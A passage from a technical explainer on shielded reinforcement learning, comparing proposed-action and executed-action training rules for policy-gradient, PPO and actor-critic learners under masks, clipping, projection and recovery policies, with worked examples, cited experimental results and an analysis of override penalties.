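The learner doesn't need to know the shield's substitution probabilities κ, because they are included in q. The same holds for longer episodes, whose probability is a product of terms from the policy, the shield and the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes every term that doesn't contain it, leaving only the scores of the proposed actions.

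The argument doesn't require the process to be Markov either. Fujita and Maeda (2018) note in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* that the basic REINFORCE method also works in non-Markovian environments. So a shield with hidden memory, which undermined the convergence argument for Q-learning, leaves this gradient unbiased as long as the learner uses complete observed returns. The gradient does become biased if κ changes with θ, as it does when a supervisor inspects the policy before intervening, or when the shield keeps drawing new actions from the policy until one is safe.

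Most implementations reduce noise by subtracting from the return a baseline b, usually an estimate of the average return in that state. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because the scores of proposed actions average to zero: Σ_a π ∇log π = ∇Σ_a π = ∇1 = 0.

### A policy that learns to propose the unsafe action

The executed-action rule replaces the score of the proposed action a with the score of the executed action ã. But ã depends on the shield as well as the policy, so its scores need not average to zero.

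Suppose the policy proposes a safe action and an unsafe action with equal probability, and the shield always executes the safe one. Let θ be the policy's preference for the safe action, with π(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The score is then 0.5 for the safe action and −0.5 for the unsafe one.

| Proposal | Probability | Proposed-action update | Executed-action update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5(r − b) | 0.5(r − b) |
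| Unsafe | 0.5 | −0.5(r − b) | 0.5(r − b) |
| Average | | 0 | 0.5(r − b) |

The correct average update is zero, because the reward is r whatever the policy proposes. The executed-action rule instead gives an average update of (1 − p)(r − b), where p is the current probability of proposing the safe action. With r = −1, b = 0 and p = 0.5, the update is −0.5, so the learner proposes the safe action less often. The update grows in magnitude as p falls, so the learner moves ever faster towards proposing only the unsafe action. With r = +1, it learns to propose the safe action and avoid overrides. Adding 2 to every reward would therefore reverse what the learner does when r = −1, although it doesn't change which actions are best.

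The water tank has only negative rewards, so at 95 litres, where the shield keeps the valve closed, a learner without a baseline would learn to propose opening it. This mistake would not affect the valve until somebody removed the shield.

An accurate baseline solves the problem in the two-action case, because b then equals r. It doesn't in general. Take the earlier crossing example with a detour, where Wait pays 1, Detour pays 4, and the shield replaces Cross with Wait. If the policy proposes all three equally often, the average reward is 2, and b = 2. It computes its probabilities with a softmax function, which turns a list of preferences, called logits, into probabilities. The average updates to the logits are:

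| Rule | Wait | Detour | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed-action | −1/3 | +2/3 | −1/3 |
| Executed-action | −2/3 | +2/3 | 0 |

The executed-action rule penalizes only Wait for the overrides that Cross caused. If both learners follow their average updates with an accurate baseline, both eventually choose Detour. But when the probability of Detour reaches 90 per cent, the proposed-action learner gives Wait and Cross 5 per cent each, while the executed-action learner gives Wait 0.9 per cent and Cross 9.1 per cent.

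These results support Krasowski and colleagues' expectation that the proposed action suits on-policy methods better. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) bounds the total bias of its gradient by adding the contributions of sampling, shield interference and an imperfect model of the environment.

### The probability that policy and shield produce an action

A learner can still compute a correct gradient from the executed action if it uses the total probability of executing that action. This is the empirical policy introduced earlier, P(ã | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) κ(ã | s, a), and its score is ∇log P(ã | s). For a shield that replaces rejected actions with draws from a fixed distribution μ, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) gives the probability of a safe action as π(ã | s) + w(s) μ(ã | s), where w(s) is the total probability of the rejected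 actions. In the two-action example this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the total remains 1 for any θ, so the score is zero.

The correct score for ã is the average of the scores of all the proposals that could have led to it, weighted by each proposal's probability given ã. Averaging makes it less noisy than the score of the proposed action. In the example, every update is exactly zero, whereas the proposed-action rule produces positive and negative updates that cancel only on average. However, the learner has to know κ, so the shield can't be a black box.

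For a mask, P is the renormalised policy, π(a | s) / Z(s), where Z(s) is the total probability that the original policy gives to safe actions. The correct score is therefore

∇log π(a | s) − ∇log Z(s).

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that this gives the true policy gradient of the masked policy. In what the paper calls naive masking, a learner samples from the masked policy but computes the gradient from the unmasked one, which leaves out the second term.

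Their example has four actions with equal logits and a reward of +1 for each. If the learner takes the first action, the unmasked gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If the third action is invalid, the correct gradient is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), which leaves the invalid action's logit unchanged. Averaged over the three valid actions, the correct gradient is zero for every logit, but naive masking gives the invalid action's logit a gradient of −0.25. With a reward of −1, that gradient would be +0.25.

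In each state, the bias of naive masking equals the average return minus the baseline, multiplied by ∇log Z(s). A fully accurate baseline would remove this bias, but not the bias in the Wait and Detour example, where the shield always substituted the same action. In practice, the baseline is an estimate, so some bias remains.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* that this mismatch can lead to a suboptimal policy even if the shield has perfect safety information. They attribute this to missing data, because an off-policy learner needs data on every action its policy might take and the shield blocks some of those actions. The missing data matters if the learner will later run without the shield. If the shield stays on, the learner needs no data on blocked actions and can simply use the shielded policy's score, as Yang and colleagues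 do. They conclude that their method converges to an optimal policy when the safety information is perfect. However, a neural network that follows a correct gradient can still stop at a local optimum.

Their shield can also handle degrees of risk. It multiplies each action's probability by the estimated chance that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An ordinary mask is the special case where every estimated chance is 0 or 1.

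The corrected gradient can be used with a shield that simply rejects actions if the shield can list all the safe ones, because Z is then the sum of the policy's probabilities for those actions. Yang and colleagues' claim that such shields can't be used because they aren't differentiable is therefore too strong. There is a real difficulty if the shield only accepts or rejects the actions the policy draws, because Z is then unknown. But the learner can add up the scores of all its draws in that step, including the rejected ones. On average, the scores of the rejected draws sum to the missing term, −∇log Z.

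### Probability ratios in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, makes several updates on each batch of data. Since the policy changes in the meantime, PPO weights each step by the ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A), where ρ is the probability ratio between the new and old policies and ε is often 0.2. The advantage A estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. Clipping removes the incentive to raise ρ above 1 + ε when A is positive, or to lower it below 1 − ε when A is negative.

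*Jackpot* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that the formula assumes the policy in the denominator generated the data. Using the executed action in the ratio breaks this assumption. At the first update on each batch, ρ is 1 and its gradient is the score of ã, so PPO starts with the bias described above. Later updates add a second error. If the policy in the two-action example raises its probability of proposing the safe action from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratio for the executed action is 1.2 at every step. But the environment receives the safe action at every step under both policies, so the correct ratio is 1. With proposed actions, the ratio is 1.2 in half the steps and 0.8 in the other half, which averages to 1.

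Masks cause the same problem. In the earlier masking example, the policy gave three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the mask blocked the first. Suppose an update changes these probabilities to 0.25, 0.45 and 0.3. The masked probabilities of the two safe actions are still 0.6 and 0.4, so the learner behaves as before. But the unmasked ratio is 1.5 for both actions, which is far enough from 1 for PPO to clip. The correct ratio is the unmasked ratio times Z_old / Z_new, which here is 1.5 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 1.

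The remedy is to store the mask with each step, as with transitions in Q-learning, but here the learner applies the mask to both policies. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) does this when it uses PPO to allocate goods under a fairness constraint.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the same remedy for a large language model. When the model generates text for training, it samples only from the more likely tokens (units of text). This limits the old policy's options but not the new policy's, which destabilised training. The remedy is to keep the old policy's mask and apply it to the new policy as well. These masks are used for text quality, not safety, but they affect the ratio in the same way.

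### Correct and naive masking in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared correct and naive masking with PPO in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The learner received +1 when a worker harvested a resource and +1 when the worker brought it back to base. They trained each method four times on each map size, for 500,000 steps per run. The mask covered the choice of which unit to command and which to attack, but not every invalid combination of the other settings. The table gives the average return at the end of training and the share of training needed for the ten-episode average return to exceed 40.

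| Map | Return, correct | Return, naive | Time to solve, correct | Time to solve, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 59.61 | 8.67% | 11.74% |
| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 11.13% | 13.97% |
| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 11.47% | 30.59% |
| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 38.50 | 18.38% | 49.14% |

Both methods found their first reward within 0.1 per cent of training, so the mask helped them explore about equally well. They differed in how quickly they learned after that. Huang and Ontañón say correct masking took roughly 12 per cent of training to solve every map, but it took 18.38 per cent on the largest. Naive masking still slowed down much more as the maps grew.

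Naive masking also changed the policy far more at each update, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Map size probably explains this. On the largest map, the learner chooses among 576 positions, of which usually only two contain a unit it can command, so an untrained policy gives valid choices a total probability of about 0.3 per cent. Naive masking can multiply the unmasked probabilities of those choices many times over without changing what the learner does, which PPO treats as a large policy change.

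The bias did not always lower the return. On the smallest map, the naive learner did better because it learned to travel to the other side and harvest more resources there. The positive rewards and PPO's baseline may have reduced the harm from the bias. In this implementation, PPO also subtracts the mean from the advantages, so the return minus the baseline averages close to zero. Four runs on one harvesting task can't show how naive masking would perform with negative rewards or a poor baseline.

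### Clipped actions

Continuous actions often have limits. A policy may propose a torque from an unbounded normal distribution, while the motor accepts only values between −1 and 1. The usual approach is to clip values outside this range to the nearest limit but compute the score from the original proposal. Fujita and Maeda confirm that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased, then reduce its variance.

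All proposals above the upper limit have the same effect, so their scores should not differ either. Fujita and Maeda's estimator, clipped action policy gradient, uses the probability of landing anywhere beyond the limit. If F is the probability that a proposal falls at or below a given value, it takes the gradient of:

- log F(−1), if the proposal is at or below −1;
- log π(a | s), if it lies between the limits;
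- log(1 − F(1)), if it is at or above 1.

Suppose the policy's mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so that about 84 per cent of proposals exceed the upper limit. The score for the mean is the value used minus 2:

| Score computed from | Proposal of 1.1 | Proposal of 3 | Average over all proposals above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.9 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Clipped action policy gradient | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
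| Executed action, ordinary formula | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Applying the ordinary policy gradient formula to the executed action gives a gradient with the wrong sign. If a torque of 1, the limit, turns out badly, the learner should lower its mean so that it reaches the limit less often. The executed-action rule instead raises the mean, which moves the policy further outside the permitted range.

Fujita and Maeda prove that their estimator has the same average as the usual one and never has a higher variance. As a check, they estimated the gradient 10,000 times in a simple task with a fixed policy, using five samples each time, and the two estimators' averages were nearly equal. In simulated control tasks, their estimator generally led to better performance. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the result to more distributions and gives a stronger guarantee of variance reduction.

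The limits may depend on the state, so the method also applies to a shield that clips each component of an action to a safe interval. If the action has several components, the policy must draw them independently. When the reward includes a penalty for the size of the correction, two proposals with the same executed action earn different rewards. Fujita and Maeda therefore use the ordinary score of the proposed action for the immediate reward and their own score for all later rewards.

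### Why projection has no ordinary density

In the torque example, the environment receives a torque of exactly 1 in about 84 per cent of cases. A density gives probability per unit of length, so no finite density can give a single point a probability of 0.84. Fujita and Maeda avoid the problem by treating the two limits as separate outcomes with their own probabilities.

Calculating the probability of an executed action is harder in more dimensions. If the safe actions form a disc, projection moves every unsafe proposal to the nearest point on the edge, so a substantial share of the probability lies on a curve that has no area. To find the probability near one point on the edge, the learner would have to add up the policy's density over all the proposals that land there. For a disc, these proposals lie along a line pointing outwards, but if the safe set has corners, a wedge of proposals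 can land on a single point. According to Markgraf and colleagues, the projected policy has no closed formula in general. Software that puts ã into the original policy's density still returns a finite number, so the mistake causes no error message.

A learner can also differentiate through the projection, but this isn't necessary for a randomised policy. Markgraf and colleagues cite a proof by Gros and colleagues (2020) that multiplying the score of the proposed action by the value or advantage of the executed action gives an unbiased gradient, so the learner never has to compute the projected density. The score of one action can be multiplied by the value of the other because proposing a and executing ã lead to the same expected return.

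Many algorithms estimate the advantage from rewards and state values, without using the action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that with such an estimate and the same starting parameters, every update is identical whether the designer treats the projection as part of the environment or part of the policy. Their proof covers algorithms that follow the policy gradient directly, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), but not PPO.

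## How are actor and critic trained when a shield corrects continuous actions?

The equivalence that Markgraf and colleagues proved for A2C relies on an advantage estimate that doesn't use the action. Many algorithms for continuous actions instead train a critic Q(s, a), which takes the action as an input, and improve the policy, called the actor, by following the critic's slope. Their results depend on both the action used to train the critic and the action at which the slope is computed.

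The simplest of them is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Its actor is a neural network π(s) that outputs a single action, such as a pair of motor torques. DDPG stores every step in a replay buffer, a collection of past transitions, and repeatedly draws random samples from it to make two updates:

1. The critic moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)), where slowly changing copies of both networks compute the target.
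2. The actor changes its parameters θ to raise Q(s, π(s)). By the chain rule, the gradient is the effect of θ on the action, ∇_θ π(s), multiplied by the critic's slope, ∇_a Q(s, a).

Twin-delayed DDPG (TD3) trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target, because an actor tends to find and exploit overestimates. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a randomised policy with a reward for staying random, but it also follows the critic's slope, measured at actions drawn from the policy. None of the three methods uses the score, so the bias described in the previous section doesn't arise in that form.

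The actor never uses rewards directly, so any error in the critic's slope at π(s) goes straight into the policy.

### Asking the critic about actions it has never seen

Under the executed-action rule, the buffer holds tuples (s, ã, r, s′), where the executed action ã is always safe. These tuples remain correct if the designer later changes the shield, whereas tuples with proposed actions become outdated because the same proposal may now have a different result.

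The critic has no data on unsafe actions. A tabular critic would leave their values at initialization, but a neural network extrapolates from the safe actions. Suppose the shield limits torque to at most 1, and the critic has correctly learned that a torque a ≤ 1 has a return of 2a. If the actor proposes a torque of 3, the critic may well estimate its value at 6, but the shield reduces the torque to 1, which is worth only 2. With γ = 0.9, a target that evaluates the proposed action in the next state is then 0.9 × (6 − 2) = 3.6 too high, and bootstrapping propagates the error to earlier states.

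As with a masked Q-learner, the learner has to apply the shield to the next action before looking up its value for the critic's target. Markgraf and colleagues do this when they train a critic on executed actions. The actor's update still relies on extrapolation if it uses the critic's gradient at the unprojected proposal.

Even a critic that extrapolated perfectly would not make this safe to do. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, point out that projecting the best action doesn't generally give the best safe action. Take two-dimensional actions with the value

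Q(a₁, a₂) = −(a₁ − 2)² − (a₂ − a₁)²

and a shield that requires a₁ ≤ 1. The best action without the shield is (2, 2). Projection turns it into (1, 2), which is worth −2. The best safe action is (1, 1), worth −1. The second coordinate was only right for a first coordinate that the shield doesn't allow.

For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the best action directly from the safe set and taking the maximum in the target over safe actions only, as with action masking.

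Krasowski and colleagues cite this work for their conclusion that Q-learning can train on proposed actions unchanged, but the cited paper doesn't examine that conclusion. It fits Q only to safe inputs and calls projection "generally disruptive" for Q-learning. The conclusion still holds in this example. A critic trained on proposals would learn that (2, 2) is worth −2 and (2, 1) is worth −1, so a learner that searched all proposals would find one that projects to the best safe action.

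### A critic that is flat outside the safe set

An actor follows the critic's slope at its current proposal rather than searching all proposals, and under the proposed-action rule that slope may be zero. If the shield turns torques of 1.5, 2 and 3 into a torque of 1, all three have the same value, so an accurate critic is flat above 1.

When actions have more than one dimension, the critic's slope is zero along each line of proposals that project to the same point, but remains nonzero across those lines. At a corner of the safe set, the slope can be zero in every direction. Markgraf and colleagues call this mapping of many proposals to one point action aliasing.

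One illustration uses a simulated quadrotor in a single fixed state. A critic was trained on random actions by supervised learning, and an actor then took 50 gradient steps. Without a shield, the actor reached the best action, which was safe. With the shield treated as part of the environment, the actor's proposals never entered the safe set, and even after projection they would not have reached the best safe action.

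The problem is worst for an exact critic. A neural network smooths the edge between the slope inside the safe set and the plateau outside it, and this error can give proposals near the edge a useful gradient. It helps less for proposals far from the edge. Randomised policies also reduce the problem, because some of their draws fall within the limit, where the critic has a slope. In the earlier example of a torque with a mean of 2 and a limit of 1, about 16 per cent of draws do.

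### Differentiating through the projection

A designer can also treat the projection as the last layer of the actor. The critic then learns from executed actions. To update the actor, the designer takes the critic's gradient at the executed action and uses the chain rule to propagate it back through the projection to the proposed action. This avoids extrapolation, because the actor's update uses the critic only at safe actions.

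The calculation needs the Jacobian of the projection, the matrix that describes how the executed action changes when the proposal changes slightly. Suppose the safe set is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary with unit normal vector n. For a proposal on the unsafe side, the Jacobian is

I − nnᵀ.

The identity matrix I would pass on every change, and subtracting nnᵀ removes the part perpendicular to the boundary.

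Suppose n = (1, 0) and the first coordinate has a limit of 1. The actor proposes (2, 0.5), and the shield executes (1, 0.5). If the critic's gradient at the executed action is (3, 1), the actor receives (0, 1). The table compares the ways of computing the update.

| Critic trained on | Where the actor reads the slope | Update to the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Executed actions | At the proposal | Depends on extrapolation |
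| Executed actions | At the executed action, ignoring the projection | (3, 1) |
| Executed actions | At the executed action, through the projection | (0, 1) |
| Proposed actions, with no error | At the proposal | (0, 1) |

The last two rows agree because a proposed action has the same value as its projection, so both apply the chain rule to the same function. A critic trained on proposed actions has to learn the effect of the projection from data, while the differentiable layer computes that effect exactly.

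Gros and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy's gradient must include the Jacobian and that omitting it generally biases the gradient. Their formula also covers curved boundaries. For a disc of radius R and a proposal at distance D from its centre, the Jacobian is (R/D)(I − nnᵀ), so the derivative along the boundary also shrinks as the proposal moves away. The paper's only simulation uses a randomised policy, so it doesn't test the correction for deterministic policies.

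The update (0, 1) is the correct gradient, since a small change to the first coordinate of the proposal has no effect. But it does not stop that coordinate from drifting. The actor's parameters affect its output in many states, so updates made for other states may push the proposal from (2, 0.5) to (5, 0.5) without changing the executed action or the return. Suppose the critic then learns that the first coordinate should be below 1, so that its slope at the executed action becomes (−3, 1). The actor still receives (0, 1), which gives it no signal to lower the first coordinate of its proposal.

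Ignoring the projection would help here because the update (−3, 1) moves the proposal towards the safe set. If the slope were (3, 1), ignoring the projection would move the proposal further outside the safe set at every step.

In *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named this the zero-gradient problem and explained it with a single action that must not be negative. Projection then works like a rectified linear unit, a common neural network component that outputs zero for every negative input. If the network's raw output is negative in most states, the actor learns nothing from most samples. They expect the problem to be most severe early in training, when the actor's proposals are likely to be far from the safe set.

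### Pulling the proposal back

The usual repair adds the squared distance between proposal and executed action to the actor's loss:

w ‖a − ã‖².

Its gradient with respect to the proposal is 2w(a − ã). In the example, a − ã = (1, 0), so with w = 0.5 the gradient is (1, 0). Subtracting it changes the actor's update from (0, 1) to (−1, 1). The first coordinate moves back towards its limit, and the second still follows the critic's gradient.

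The loss's pull on the proposed action weakens as the action approaches the boundary of the safe set, and is zero there. This suits tasks where the best safe action lies on the boundary. If the best action lies further inside, the proposal may settle at the boundary before the critic's full gradient takes effect, as happened in a demonstration by Markgraf and colleagues. The loss also counts only the current step's correction, so an action that needs no correction now but leads to many later gets no penalty.

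Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic to deal with both limitations. This penalty critic estimates the discounted sum of all future squared distances, and its target is

w ‖a − ã‖² + γ Q_pen(s′, a′).

The penalty critic learns from proposed actions, because only the proposal determines how large the correction is. The task critic still learns from executed actions. The actor's update is the task critic's gradient, backpropagated through the projection, minus the penalty critic's gradient at the proposed action. In the demonstration, this moved the actor's proposals into the interior of the safe set.

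### Shield in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the shield is part of the environment or part of the policy, so any difference comes from learning. They tested both placements with TD3 on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The critic learned from proposed actions when the shield was in the environment and from executed actions when the shield was in the policy. In the second case, the actor's gradient passed through the projection.

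Each configuration had seven training runs, and each run was evaluated on ten random seeds. The table gives average returns. For methods with a weight w, it gives the highest average among the four weights tried. The reward penalty, which is subtracted from the reward, is w times the squared distance.

| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
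|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a repair, differentiating through the projection performed clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several runs failed to converge. Markgraf and colleagues explain that the projection's Jacobian always removes part of the gradient, whereas a learned critic is never perfectly flat.

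On the pendulum, the plain version did slightly better than the version with the shield in the environment. This is surprising on this account, because the pendulum's action has only one dimension and the Jacobian of an unsafe proposal is therefore zero. The shield corrected only about four actions per episode, so the actor probably learned enough from the states where its proposals were already safe.

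Both repairs improved the results on every task. The distance loss did best in navigation, where the shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles and the best safe actions tend to lie on the boundary. The penalty critic did better on the other three tasks.

Markgraf and colleagues also conclude that a flat critic hinders learning only when the critic is perfect, but their quadrotor results suggest that flatness can also hinder learning when the critic is learned. When the shield was part of the environment and there was no penalty, it corrected about 194 actions per episode. Adding the reward penalty reduced this to 46 and raised the return.

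The comparison of repaired methods is less certain than that of the plain ones, because choosing the best of four weights favours every method that has a weight, and results varied widely between runs. Markgraf and colleagues report that, in their statistical tests, at least one repaired policy version always matched or beat the penalised environment version. But computing the Jacobian is slow. Training with the shield in the policy took 3.6 times as long in navigation and about 12 times as long for the quadrotor and the building.

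### Training the actor towards a safe target

Lin and colleagues avoid the Jacobian altogether. Their method, neural Frank-Wolfe policy optimisation, turns the actor's update into a regression problem:

1. Project the actor's proposal onto the safe set.
2. Read the critic's slope at the projected action, and find the safe action that lies furthest in that direction.
3. Move a fraction α of the way from the projected action to that safe action. The result is a reference action, which is safe because the safe set is convex.
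4. Train the actor to propose the reference action, using the squared error.

Suppose both coordinates in the running example must lie between −1 and 1, and α = 0.1. The proposal is again (2, 0.5), and its projection is (1, 0.5). If the critic's slope is (−3, 1), the furthest safe action in that direction is (−1, 1), and the reference action is (0.8, 0.55). The actor therefore learns to propose an action inside the safe set, whereas the chain rule would have left the proposal's first coordinate at 2.

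Lin and colleagues compared this with three versions of DDPG, using five random seeds. The first projected actions but ignored the projection when updating the actor. The second also subtracted the distance between the proposed and projected actions from the reward. The third used OptLayer, a differentiable projection layer. The table gives the average return over the last ten evaluations.

| Task | Frank-Wolfe | Projection | Projection, penalty | Differentiable layer |
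|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, 5 stations | −15,132 | −16,123 | −16,123 | −16,686 |
| Network traffic | 13,771 | 1,514 | 9,010 | 1,668 |
| Two-joint arm | −4.76 | −11.15 | −8.66 | −7.25 |
| Running robot | 6,513 | 2,747 | 3,065 | 1,399 |

With the differentiable layer, the agent learned almost nothing in the bike-sharing task, which involves distributing 150 bikes over five stations with room for 35 each. Lin and colleagues measured the gradient and found that it was never zero after the projection but mostly close to zero before it. Such small gradients are likely here because the stations have only 25 spare spaces in total. The safe set is therefore small, and most distant proposals project onto its corners or edges, where little or no gradient passes back through the layer.

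The plain projection method had the extrapolation problem instead. According to Lin and colleagues, its critic trained on feasible actions, but its actor mostly used the critic's slope at infeasible ones. The version with a penalty had the same mismatch, and it attached the penalty to the executed action, which was safe. It did no better than projection alone in the bike-sharing task.

The differentiable layer beat both other DDPG versions on the two-joint arm, so it isn't always the worse choice. The underlying algorithm also matters. On the running robot, SAC with plain projection scored 4,874, far more than any of the three DDPG versions. However, more than 75 per cent of its steps needed correction, compared with only 3 per cent for the Frank-Wolfe method.

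### Gradients from a simulator

Some learners don't have to estimate the slope of the immediate reward, because they train in a simulator that can be differentiated. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield to this kind of training. The gradient of one step's reward with respect to the proposal is

∂r/∂a = (∂r/∂ã + ∂r/∂s′ · ∂s′/∂ã) · ∂ã/∂a.

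The bracket contains the executed action's direct effect on the reward and its indirect effect through the next state. The last factor is the shield's Jacobian, so even a perfect model of the environment doesn't prevent the loss of gradient.

Walter and colleagues therefore want a shield whose Jacobian passes on changes in every direction. The rescaling used for continuous masks does this in simple cases. In the earlier torque example, any change in the proposed action changes the executed action by half as much. Projection passes on the whole change when the proposal is inside the safe range and none of it when the proposal is outside. However, rescaling also alters proposals that were already safe, which conflicts with another of their aims, to intervene as little as possible.

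One approach adapts projection and the ray mask by changing either the mapping from proposed to safe actions or the way gradients pass back through it. The ray mask extends rescaling to more general safe sets. On three control tasks, the shielded learners matched or exceeded both unshielded training and methods that estimate the gradient from samples.

### When a second policy takes over

Projection keeps the executed action close to the proposed one, but *Recovery RL* (2020) replaces the proposed action completely. A task policy pursues only the reward, and a separate recovery policy takes control when a violation of the safety constraints is likely. Before the task policy starts training, the method uses existing data to learn where violations happen.

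If the task policy trains on its own proposals, as Goodall and Belardinelli report, it learns about the shielded process. The recovery policy's action doesn't depend on the details of the rejected proposal, so there is no useful Jacobian to carry a gradient back to the task policy. Training on proposals has the practical advantage that the critic can still learn that proposals which trigger a recovery lead to lower returns than safe ones nearby, and a smooth network will have a gradient between the two.

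An estimate of danger needs to be trained on the executed action. Suppose a robot proposes driving into a wall, and the recovery policy brakes. If the risk estimate were trained on the proposal and the harmless outcome, it would rate driving into the wall as safe. The recovery policy would then no longer be triggered, and the robot would crash. Markgraf and colleagues divide the data the other way round. They train the task critic on executed actions and the penalty critic on proposed ones, because the penalty critic predicts corrections, not danger.

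Recovery RL beat the best of five earlier methods in all six simulated tasks. It traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot. These figures compare complete methods, so they don't show how much the choice of recorded action contributed.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the critic on the executed action. This is sound for a risk estimate, and also for a task critic if both the critic's target and the actor's update apply the shield to the action before the critic evaluates it. Many designs, including the plain DDPG with projection, don't apply the shield in the actor's update, so their actors follow critic gradients that no data supports.

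## What does a penalty for the rejected action change?

In the crossing example, training on proposed actions left Cross and Wait tied at a value of 1, so training did not discourage the learner from proposing Cross. If the designer subtracts a penalty p from the reward at each override, the value of Cross falls to 1 − p while Wait stays at 1, and the learner proposes Wait.

### Why any positive penalty is enough in the limit

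Write V*(s) for the best value in the shielded process without a penalty. Two steps show that a penalty breaks the tie and leaves this value unchanged:

1. Penalties only lower returns, so no policy can earn more than V*(s). A policy that proposes the best safe action in every state never pays a penalty, so it still earns V*(s).
2. Proposing a blocked action earns the average value of its substitutes minus p. This is at most V*(s) − p, so the best safe proposal is always better.

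The penalty can be tiny because the shield already prevents the learner from gaining anything by proposing an unsafe action. Without a shield, the penalty has to outweigh any reward the unsafe action could bring. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human block disastrous actions in Atari games, then trained a classifier to take over. They also trained a comparison agent that received penalties for these actions but could still take them. In Pong, they set the penalty 46 points above the best return their agents had achieved without oversight, and in Road Runner they set it 15,000 points above.

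The proof assumes that the learner could have proposed the substitute itself. Suppose the shield replaces Cross with Detour, which yields 4, but Detour is not among the learner's own options. Without a penalty, continuing from state 1 is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, more than the 3 for stopping. With a penalty p, continuing is worth 0.9 × (4 − p), so any p above about 0.67 makes the learner stop and lose 0.6. This situation arises when an emergency controller can brake harder than the policy can.

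The learner must also observe everything that determines whether the shield will intervene. In the water tank, the level alone doesn't determine whether the three-second rule blocks opening the valve. If the learner observes only the level, and the rule blocks opening the valve half the time at 50 litres, a penalty of p = 5 lowers the estimate for opening it there by 2.5, even though opening it is safe and may be useful the other half of the time.

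### Penalties that keep a learner away from safe states

Even when both assumptions hold, a penalty can do harm while the learner is still exploring. Suppose an on-policy learner such as Sarsa proposes Wait in state 2 95 per cent of the time and Cross the other 5 per cent. Since the shield makes it wait either way, the value of the state is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.05p.

At p = 20 this is 0, although a learner that always proposed waiting would get 1. If stopping in state 1 gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 3, the best policy would be to continue, for a return of 0.9. Sarsa would stop if p exceeded about 8.9, and it would be avoiding a state because it contains a blocked action, not because the state is dangerous.

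More generally, if the learner proposes blocked actions in a state with probability δ, the penalty lowers the state's value by δp. Early in training, δ may be large. For example, a learner that chooses at random between Wait and Cross values state 2 at 0 when p = 2, and it may stop visiting the state before it has learned to wait there. Q-learning avoids this problem because its target uses the value of waiting, which is 1.

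An example from Space Invaders shows that an off-policy learner can avoid safe states too. Saunders and colleagues treated shooting one's own defensive barriers as a disaster. After a human had blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes never moved under the other two. They estimated that the human would have needed about 70 hours to collect examples there, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen. The agent used Double DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, whose target does not include penalties expected from future exploration, so those penalties can't be the direct cause. The neural network may instead have generalized the low value of firing under the barrier to nearby positions, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

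For example, suppose a shield limits torque to 1 and the critic can only fit a straight line. Torques of 0 and 1 earn returns of 0 and 2. A proposed torque of 2 earns 2 − p, because the shield reduces it to 1 and the agent receives a penalty of p. The best-fitting line through these three points has a slope of 1 − p/2. If p is above 2, the slope is negative, and an actor that follows it lowers the torque towards 0, although 1 is safe and earns the most. A neural network can fit a sharper drop at the limit, but it needs enough data near the limit.

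An overcautious shield causes the learner to be penalised for some safe actions. While the shield stays the same, a wrongly blocked action is unavailable anyway, so penalising it doesn't change the best achievable return. But if the designer later relaxes the shield, the learner starts with a low estimate for an action it may now take. Saunders and colleagues suggest setting the classifier's threshold so low at first that it blocks many safe actions, then raising it until the agent can learn the task. Under that schedule, the agent would have to unlearn the low estimates caused by early penalties.

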